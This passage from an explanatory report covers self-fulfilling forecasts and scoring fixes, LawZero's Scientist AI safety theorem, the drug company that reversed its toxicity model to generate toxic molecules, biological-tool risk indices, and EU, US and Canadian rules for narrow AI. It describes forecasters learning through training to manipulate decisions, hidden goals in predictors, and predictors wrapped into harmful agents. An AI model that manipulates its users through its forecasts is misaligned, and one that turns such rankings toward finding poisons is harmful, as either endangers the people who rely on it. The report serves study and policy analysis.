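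Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one of two forecasters tells the lie about plan A and the other is honest. The regulator believes the more hopeful forecast for each plan, so she still chooses A. The liar's expected loss is 0.92 and the honest forecaster's is 0.69, so the liar ends up about 0.22 behind. Steering the regulator to the more predictable plan wouldn't help a forecaster either, because it would make prediction easier for both. Hudson proves that with this scoring the regulator gets her preferred plan in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no forecaster could gain by changing only its own answers.

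The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It also requires a sufficiently detailed list of actions. In Hudson's example, a professor who asks only about restaurants leaves the forecasters free to influence which dish he orders. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes in advance, only these zero-sum rules work. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest forecasts of this kind by accident.

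He tested the remedy in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately allowing training to exploit the forecast's effect on the decision. Without the remedy, the model became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate about actions in general, and its users stopped benefiting from further training. With the remedy, both kinds of accuracy improved and users kept benefiting. One version of the remedy also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training without the incentive.

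Heitzig proposes a forecaster that still influences outcomes but cannot choose between self-consistent answers. It would report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that readers could bring about by acting on any part of it, and the forecaster must report the smallest such set. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set always exists.

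The bank would have a 5% chance of failing if nobody published a forecast, so the set starts with 5%. Announcing 5% would lower the probability to 3%, so the set must also include 3%. Announcing 3% would lower it to about 2.3%, and further steps approach 2%. If answers have to be intervals, the forecaster reports 2–5%, and no calculation of expected loss can move the answer towards 99%. But this method requires predicting how people would react to every set the forecaster might announce, which is much harder than predicting how they would react to single numbers. The smallest set also leaves out the possibility of a bank run. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for this bank the interval would have to stretch from 2% to 99%, and publishing that might itself frighten depositors.

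### The Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero aims to build a predictor, the Scientist AI, that is highly intelligent but has few means to act and no goals.

A model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate agents, because people write to persuade, deceive or get things done. Branwen thought this worry was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. LawZero's design addresses this danger by labelling the training data by source. For example, the record "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upwards" is true even though the society's claim isn't. The predictor has to explain why someone made the claim,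 and users ask it whether the claim is true, not what a person would say next.

LawZero also rules out any training signal based on what the predictor's answers cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the training target as the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a neutral starting assumption. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor, or choose between versions, because of results after release. This excludes both the outcome scoring in the bank example and the selection that Krueger's team studied. The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the service announced 99%.

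When several forecasts are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which to publish to separate code with written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would be the forecast of a 2% chance of failure. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, which is to pick the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the least certain forecast, the service would announce a 50% chance, making the bank 25 times as likely to fail as the 2% forecast would. A rule can be free of hidden goals and still choose badly, so the explicit preference for less harm seems better here, even though it requires someone to define harm.

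### What the 2026 safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if its released answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts to be too risky. In simplified notation,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

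*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible starting predictors that fit the target about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards harmful results, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

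The figure's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, as it was for the flood offices that shared one forecast. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so one general tendency to underestimate the harm from chatbots could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million in some group had that tendency, and the tendency let the harm through, *R* would be at least one in a million however many judgements the harm required. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors barely affect how well a predictor fits the target.

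Nobody can currently calculate *C* or *R* directly. The researchers suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with a similar fit. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, and most of the evidence that they hold has yet to be gathered.

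Yudkowsky had earlier objected that a powerful AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because finding a good answer among countless bad ones is a kind of planning. LawZero partly accepts this in its design, where one component generates hypotheses and arguments freely and the neutral predictor evaluates them. A misleading argument does no harm if the predictor identifies it as misleading. A hidden goal inside the predictor would be more serious, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it might involve knowledge the system never puts into words. They reply that such a goal could cause the kind of harm they consider only by producing coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare, so their reply depends on how strong the case for a small *R* is.

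The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between predictors. It defines safety by what the data imply, so the guardrail may not detect a hazard that the data show no sign of. These exclusions matter for narrow systems because missed storms and shared errors are honest mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. Karnofsky's two steps show how easy that would be, since programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can also recombine them. A short program could list possible actions, query the predictor for the probability that each would achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. LawZero itself is researching agents that combine its predictor with guardrails, but someone else could leave the guardrails out. If such a program's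 goal were to make the bank fail, it would query the predictor for the most damaging forecast, get the accurate answer of 99%, and publish that forecast.

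## Can a narrow predictor be dangerous in the hands of one user?

Someone who wanted to bring down a bank with an honest forecaster would also need the public to believe the forecast. But one person can use a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous without anyone else seeing or believing its predictions, which don't change the molecules. Any danger comes from what the model predicts and what the user wants, however few people use it.

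### From scoring to searching

Any model that scores candidates can help someone find the ones with high scores, most simply by scoring a long list and keeping the top scorers. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* mentions a beneficial case, in which researchers screened millions of structures and found a possible new antibiotic within weeks. Generative models instead propose new candidates that should have a desired property. *High-throughput virtual screening for organic electronics* calls this inverse design, because chemists usually design a compound before predicting its properties.

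A model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for searching. Suppose that 100 of a million compounds kill a certain bacterium, and that a laboratory can test only 100 compounds. If it picks them at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. If a model's top 10,000 candidates include 90 of the 100, and the laboratory picks at random from those, its chance rises to about 60%, even though more than 99% of the candidates don't work. Michigan's fraud system was also usually wrong, and it did great harm because the agency treated each finding as a verdict. Someone who is searching, by contrast, loses only time on a failed candidate and may need only one success.

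A drug company uses a toxicity predictor to steer its search away from poisons. To do this, the predictor must rank poisonous molecules above harmless ones, so a user can search for poisons with the same ranking. Making the predictor more accurate would make it more useful for both purposes.

This reversal matters only if people can make the thing that scores highly. A hurricane model also ranks dangerous events, but nobody can create the worst storm in its ensemble. An attacker could use an accurate forecast only to choose when to act, like the army that times a release from the dam.

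### The drug company that reversed its search

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. Its researchers later wrote, "The thought had never previously struck us." King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how they prepared. They changed their software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules it rated as highly toxic, including a known chemical weapon and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

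Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, found the experience surreal because the output looked so much like the company's normal work. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The researchers called the result a wake-up call but didn't propose giving up such models. They recommended that developers offer them through a controlled online interface and release code and data on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities, discussion of misuse in funding applications, and better ethical training for students, especially those in computing. They warned that companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks. Of these measures, the controlled interface would do most to stop a user with bad intentions, but only if no equally good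 model is free to download.

The exercise didn't show that anyone could turn the list into weapons. The company made none of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted. The list included a known weapon, which suggests that the scores tracked real toxicity to some degree, but this is weak evidence about the new molecules.

The highest scores are also the ones most likely to be exaggerated. Suppose each score is the true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores four points above average then has an expected true value only two points above average. A wider search finds higher scores but also larger overestimates. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that many generated molecules are unstable or impossible to make, and that a search guided by scores can produce structures that violate chemical constraints.

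Even companies with good laboratories find it hard to turn a design into a useful substance. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer research, notes that developers have to take deliberate steps to ensure that a molecule they design can be made, and that it may still not work in patients. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for an attacker, because a poison doesn't have to treat a disease, but the attacker would still have to make the poison and use it.

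The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay thought the alarm was misplaced. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he called AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough such weapons. History supports him to some extent, since the Aum Shinrikyo cult made a known nerve agent without AI and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. His objection is strong against the idea that AI first made such attacks possible, but weaker against the researchers' more modest point that people in their field were building tools without thinking about misuse.

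### How the biological tools index rated 57 tools

The company's exercise tested only its own software. In September 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a survey of the field, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It covers eight kinds of tool, including ones that design proteins, help to develop vaccines or predict the properties of pathogens. The researchers found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess in detail.

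*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) uses two criteria, which the researchers combined into one rating. The first is whether a tool has capabilities relevant to misuse. The second is its maturity and availability, meaning how well developed it is and how easily people can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two groups.

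| Rating | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 tools in the highest group (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers were apparently not restricting the more worrying tools any more than the others. A separate study of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

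The 23% is a share of 57 tools picked for being advanced, and the share among all 1,100 is probably much lower. A red rating marks a tool as a priority for attention, which doesn't mean that someone could cause an epidemic with it. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the public index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

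Laboratory tests can't easily settle the matter either. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that using a tool to design a new virus and then testing how dangerous the virus is would probably be too risky and too expensive. It suggests that governments regularly review the published evidence instead. Such a review can miss capabilities nobody has written about, but it doesn't require anyone to make a dangerous virus.

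Any list of tools soon goes out of date, since developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is therefore developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will track new tools continuously. RAND will publish summaries and share detailed assessments with trusted governments. Developers will be able to estimate the risk of their own tools with a calculator, but it won't certify that a tool is safe.

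### Are physical skills still the main barrier?

Design is only one step towards a weapon. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes misuse as a chain that runs from choosing a method through design, manufacture and testing to use. Each step takes expertise or resources. How much a design tool adds to the danger therefore depends on whether design was the step holding the user back. The table shows two invented cases.

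| User | Chance the design is good enough | Chance of completing every other step | Chance of success | With a perfect design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur copying a known weapon | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Expert laboratory attempting a new one | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

The tool barely helps the amateur, but it makes the laboratory a hundred times as likely to succeed. GovAI similarly suggests that narrow biological tools may advance what experts can do more than they help unskilled people.

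Critics who consider physical skills the main barrier are mostly thinking of amateurs, and the best direct evidence supports them. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which access to chatbots from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with access made modestly more progress on some steps. In another study, which used only computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with just the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work, and that hands-on skill is still a substantial obstacle.

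Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overstate this obstacle and that relying on it gives a false sense of security. The trial doesn't refute them, because it tested chatbots that are now well over a year old, and 153 people may be too few to reveal a modest benefit. Those were also general chatbots, so the trial is only indirect evidence about narrow tools.

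For expert laboratories, the reassuring evidence is about the limits of the tools. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the research and found that it was often speculative and gave no sign of an immediate risk from the biological tools of the time. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that no published study had yet used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. RAND's Steph Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." She was more concerned about open-source tools than about those that drug companies keep to themselves.

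Many narrow tools take expertise to use, because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret technical output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that general-purpose AI agents can increasingly do this work. A tool that only a few hundred specialists can operate today could become usable by many more people without any change to its code. Anyone assessing the tool would also have to consider the general systems that can run it.

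### When the subject matter is enough

The index's criteria don't include how many people use a tool, whether it acts automatically or how directly its output affects other systems. The index does consider availability, but not as a measure of scale. A tool with fifty users can be more concerning than one with a million if one of the fifty has bad intentions and the more widely used tool predicts nothing that anyone could turn into a weapon.

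Harm from a biological tool can spread further than harm from a chemical one. An attacker using a poison has to make and distribute more of it to reach more victims, but a pathogen can pass from person to person, so an outbreak can grow even if only one person started it. One user could therefore cause society-wide harm after using a tool once, even if the tool is not widely adopted, autonomous or tightly coupled.

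A rough calculation shows why even a small chance of this matters. Suppose 2,000 people use a biological tool, one user in 10,000 has murderous intentions, and the tool adds one in 1,000 to that person's chance of causing an epidemic that kills 5 million. The expected number of deaths is

2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 5,000,000 = 1,000

If the worst outcome were a poisoning that killed 50 people, the same calculation would give 0.01 deaths. These numbers are all invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. If the last three figures in the first calculation were each ten times too high, the answer would fall from 1,000 deaths to one. That is a good reason to assess the tools with the most dangerous subject matter individually, but not to restrict biological tools in general.

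Restrictions can also lead to deaths. Campbell and colleagues stress that accurate toxicity predictors protect people from compounds that look useful but would accidentally harm them, and that precautions can defeat their own purpose if they block research into more likely dangers. On the invented figures, keeping a single deadly drug off the market would easily justify a toxicity predictor's risk of misuse. The case for restricting access is much stronger for a tool that could help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, even if it also helps develop vaccines.

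Such a tool has to be assessed before release because, as Zakaria notes, nobody can recall an open-source tool once people around the world have copied it. Michigan, by contrast, could have switched off its fraud system at any time. Many of these tools need only modest computing power, so a rule that applied only to very large training runs would miss them.

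## What do AI laws look at when they judge a narrow tool?

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about very large training runs, but it applies only to general-purpose models. Most fraud detectors and market models also need too little computing power to fall under such a rule. A separate test for narrow tools depends on what their developers intend them to do. Neither test measures how much damage a failure would cause, so a forecast that millions of people rely on can fall outside both.

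### Generality and training compute

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of distinct tasks the model can competently perform, which is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to count tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

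Suppose a company has 1,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10²³ operations in about three days, 10²⁴ in a month and 10²⁵ in nine or ten months.

One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to simulate the weather. That is ten times the compute threshold, but the model isn't general-purpose because it can only simulate weather. A model can be excluded even if it both exceeds the threshold and generates language. For example, a model that only transcribes speech may have needed just as much computing power, but it is excluded because it does only one job.

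The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider, among other things, whether the model has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a weather model can't legally have it, even if every flood office in Europe relies on that model.

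This arrangement is defensible. Nobody can list everything people might do with a general model, but its developer knows before release how much compute went into training it, which is a rough guide to its abilities. A weather model's uses are much easier to list, so lawmakers can regulate those instead. Compute would also be a poor guide to the harm a narrow tool can do, as Michigan's fraud system showed. The arrangement works only if the list of regulated uses includes the dangerous ones.

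### The list of high-risk uses

A high-risk system is legal but must meet requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A narrow tool can enter this category in two ways. It can perform a safety function in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, if that product needs an outside assessment. Otherwise, its intended purpose must be listed in Annex III of the Act.

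Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. Most of the examples here come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026).

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk under this heading |
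|---|---|---|
| Education | Judging whether an applicant should get a place | Suggesting courses that match a pupil's stated interests |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Estimating whether a particular person will reoffend | An accounting firm's own search for money laundering |
| Critical infrastructure | Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting electricity demand |

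The list is most thorough on decisions about individuals. It covers software that decides who gets public benefits, as Michigan's did, and algorithms that score job applicants. It doesn't mention storm warnings, monsoon forecasts for farmers or programs that trade shares. The listed police uses concern particular people, so they don't seem to cover maps of where crime is likely. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, includes predicting whether an individual will commit an offence among nine prohibited practices, but only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits.

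A tool's intended purpose is the one its developer states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission warns that a developer who markets a tool for high-risk uses can't avoid the rules for high-risk tools by excluding those uses in the terms of service. If a customer changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the developer's duties. A water company that connected a university's research forecast to a drinking-water safety system could therefore become responsible for the forecast.

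However, the number of users doesn't affect the classification. If one flood office uses a model and 299 others later install it, its intended purpose stays the same, and so does its legal class. Some dangerous software may not count as AI under the Act, which excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The selling algorithm of May 2010 would probably be excluded, because it followed a fixed rule to sell at 9% of trading volume.

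### Four exemptions and the profiling rule

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class if it has little influence on the decision. Article 6(3) of the Act gives four grounds, and a system needs only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
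- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement or influencing it unless a person properly reviews the case.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

Prediction systems rarely qualify for an exemption. The Commission's draft denies the first exemption to systems that score or rank cases, and the last to systems that recommend a decision on a particular case. A fraud-scoring system does both, so it would get neither exemption.

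Developers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, and no one separately assesses whether an exempted system is dangerous. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, still requires exempted systems to be entered in an EU database. Before release, developers must also document why they think the exemption applies, and national authorities can ask to see that document.

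None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. If a school's sorting program also predicted which applicants would drop out, it would always be high-risk, however minor its part in the admission decision. Customs software that uses a shipment's route and contents to estimate whether the shipment breaks the rules doesn't count as profiling, because it evaluates goods.

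This rule closes a loophole, because predictions about people can affect a decision even when the developer describes them as background information. But it applies only to uses already listed in Annex III. Ranking posts by predicted clicks isn't listed, even though social media feeds predict the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people. A separate EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to society.

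### Why adding a person doesn't change the class

Under the Commission's draft, requiring a member of staff to approve every output doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. That involvement matters only as evidence for one of the four exemptions, for example by showing that the software merely prepares the file. Once a system is classed as high-risk, the law requires human oversight.

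The Commission's rule seems right, even though it treats a carefully supervised system like one that nobody checks. A hospital that has every scan read twice, once without the AI, has reduced the risk and might expect lighter duties. But the developer has to classify the product before selling it, when it can't know how carefully its customers' staff will work. Radiologists and other experts often accept wrong advice, so an instruction to check the output is weak evidence that anyone will catch the errors. The Commission's own examples don't always follow the rule.

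### A forecaster that could disturb the power supply

The last example in the draft's chapter on electricity is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, which are gaps between the electricity that power stations produce and the amount people use. A human worker supervises the system, which may forecast, for instance, each 15-minute interval. The forecasts help the operator plan and directly influence companies that trade electricity.

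The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead these companies, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. Even so, it would not class the system as high-risk, because of the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

Suppose a forecast shows a shortage of 300 megawatts when supply and demand are actually equal. Ten companies see it, and each releases 100 megawatts from its batteries to earn the higher price. The grid now has 1,000 megawatts too much. Customers notice nothing if the operator's reserves can absorb 1,500 megawatts, but if they can absorb only 600, equipment may start to disconnect to prevent damage. A correct forecast could also cause trouble, since the same response to a real shortage of 300 megawatts would leave a surplus of 700.

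The draft classifies a system in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and is intended for an operator that a national government has identified as critical. Under the draft, developers should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency is normally excluded.

The best argument for requiring a direct link is that almost every forecast can harm someone indirectly. A wrong temperature forecast can leave a power company short of fuel, and a wrong forecast of football attendance can overload a railway. If any plausible chain of events were enough to bring a tool under the law, developers couldn't tell in advance which rules applied, and thousands of harmless tools would need expensive paperwork. Some operators might keep an older, less accurate forecast to avoid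 the cost. Grids also have reserves and automatic protection that don't depend on the forecast, and safety money is often better spent on these.

The argument against requiring a direct link between a system and the harm is that forecasts usually do harm through the people who act on them, as in the 1987 stock market crash. The requirement excludes all such harm, however likely or large.

| | Water-pressure sensor | Grid forecaster |
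|---|---|---|
| Serious error | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| Chance that other safeguards fail | 1 in 1 | 1 in 100 |
| People affected when they do | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Average number affected per year | 10 | 10,000 |

The forecaster's extra step makes each error 100 times less likely to reach the public, but an error that does reach the public affects 10,000 times as many people. The draft would class the sensor as high-risk but not the forecaster. Its rule is based on the number of steps between the error and the harm, but the probability that an error gets through those steps matters more.

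Other examples in the draft suggest that the line is hard to draw even using its own criteria. A system that predicts sewage overflows is high-risk, although someone presumably has to respond to the prediction. So is a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers. A system that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement doesn't affect the class.

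The draft also excludes a system that warns a control centre of coming power cuts, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. That reason doesn't cover missed faults. If staff rely on the warnings and the system misses a real fault, they may lose the time they needed to switch loads, much as the invented port lost two days of evacuation because a forecast was too mild.

### An amendment that may change the answer

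The Commission published its draft in May 2026, and in July lawmakers amended the parts of the Act that the grid example depends on. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. Under that text, AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance, with no safety role, doesn't count as a safety component. But the Act's next paragraph makes an exception for any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

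That exception could cover the grid forecaster. A long power cut endangers people who depend on medical equipment at home, and the Commission has already accepted that a malfunction could disrupt supply. The developer could reply that the word "would" requires more than a remote possibility, and that the reserves normally prevent any harm. It could also point to the amendment's stated aim of stopping the definition from covering too many systems, and to an older passage in the Act's preamble that describes safety components in infrastructure as *directly* protecting it. The preamble helps courts interpret the law, but it doesn't override the articles.

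The law is probably better read as making the forecaster's class depend on the grid's reserves. A failed forecast would endanger people if the reserves can't reliably absorb the largest error it is likely to cause, but not otherwise. The companies between the developer and the people at risk are no reason to ignore that danger. The developer would need to know something about the grid, but a company that sells forecasts to grid operators can reasonably be expected to ask.

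### Which rules apply now

The Commission has not yet settled this point. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that it missed a February 2026 deadline for its guidelines and released the draft on 19 May. In July, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still listed the guidelines as due, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

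Developers also have more time than they expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the main high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
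| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems didn't appear until October 2026.

If a company starts using a listed system before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency could therefore install a fraud detector like Michigan's next year and run it for more than two years before the high-risk duties applied, although it would still have to follow data protection and other laws.

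Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess, before using them, how the systems affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission is seeking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The requirement gives users, as well as developers, a reason to consider who could be harmed.

### How the EU can extend its list

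The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it. Article 7(2) sets out what it must consider, and these factors come much closer to the features that made the earlier cases dangerous. They include:

- how widely people use the system, or are likely to
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect
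- whether the people affected can opt out
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome

The Commission must also consider harm that has already occurred, the system's benefits and the protection that other laws provide. The Act doesn't allow the Commission to treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

If the developer of the grid forecaster had to apply these factors, it would find the risk much harder to dismiss, because the forecast influences many companies, they have only minutes to react, and households can't opt out of the grid. But it is the Commission that applies Article 7(2), to decide whether to add a whole category of use. Every product in that category then gets the same class, so a forecaster with one small customer would face the same rules as one that served a continent.

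Any use the Commission adds must also belong to one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as a use already on the list. Grid forecasting meets the first condition because critical infrastructure is one of the areas. Storm forecasting is harder to place. The Commission might argue that it belongs with essential public services, where Annex III already lists systems that rank emergency calls. If that argument failed, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to cover storm forecasting.

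It would make sense to keep a fixed list for most products and use the Article 7(2) factors more often to update it. Developers need a rule they can apply before they know who will buy a product, while the Commission can wait for evidence of how people use the product. The weakness is that updates are slow. A popular forecasting service can gain millions of users in a few months, but changing the list requires a study, a draft and up to several months for lawmakers to object.

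### The American and Canadian tests

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but its federal agencies must assess the AI they use. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on critical infrastructure. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document why a particular case is not. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The memorandum gave them a year to comply or stop using the system.

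This test could apply to a storm forecast, which the European list doesn't mention. The National Hurricane Center uses DeepMind's model alongside several others, so it could argue that no single one is a principal basis for its warnings. If it retired the others, that argument would fail, and DeepMind's model would become high-impact without any change to its code. That is sensible, because the model's forecasts would no longer be checked against others. The wording is weak, though, because an official who wants to avoid the extra work can describe the software as one input among many, even if staff almost always do what it recommends.

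Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people or businesses. The questions cover the system's design, its data, the kind of decision and the likely effects, including how long they would last and whether they could be reversed. The answers produce a risk score, and its percentage of the maximum places the system in one of four impact levels.

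| Level | Score | Typical effect | Can the system make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | No, a person must |

Departments also earn points for precautions such as consultation and checks on data quality. If they earn at least 80% of the points available, the risk score falls by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. These precautions reduce risk, but they don't make a wrongly refused benefit easier to reverse, so it is odd that they can remove the safeguard meant for decisions that are hard to undo.

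The Canadian test depends more than the European list on how a department uses a system, and it sets requirements for the department at each level. But its scope is much narrower, because it applies only to administrative decisions about particular clients. It covers a fraud detector but not a public flood forecast.

| | EU list | Article 7(2) | US federal test | Canadian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
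| Who applies it | The developer | The Commission | The agency using the AI | The department using the system |
| Main question | What is it for? | Should this use join the list? | Is its output a principal basis for an important decision? | How serious are the effects of the decision? |
| Does human involvement matter? | Only for the exemptions | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Is reversibility a separate factor? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

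The American and Canadian tests both assess one organisation's use of a tool at a time. If twelve agencies bought the same fraud detector, each agency would have to consider the people it might wrongly accuse, but neither test would require anyone to consider the effect of all twelve making the same mistake in the same month.

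## Which criteria take account of scale and coupling, and how do they judge real systems?

Bank supervisors already score banks on how much damage each bank's failure would do to everyone else. This method covers several things that the EU, American and Canadian tests leave out, though it doesn't score models. Supervisors have also begun listing what they need to know about AI that many firms share, but they have little of the data so far.

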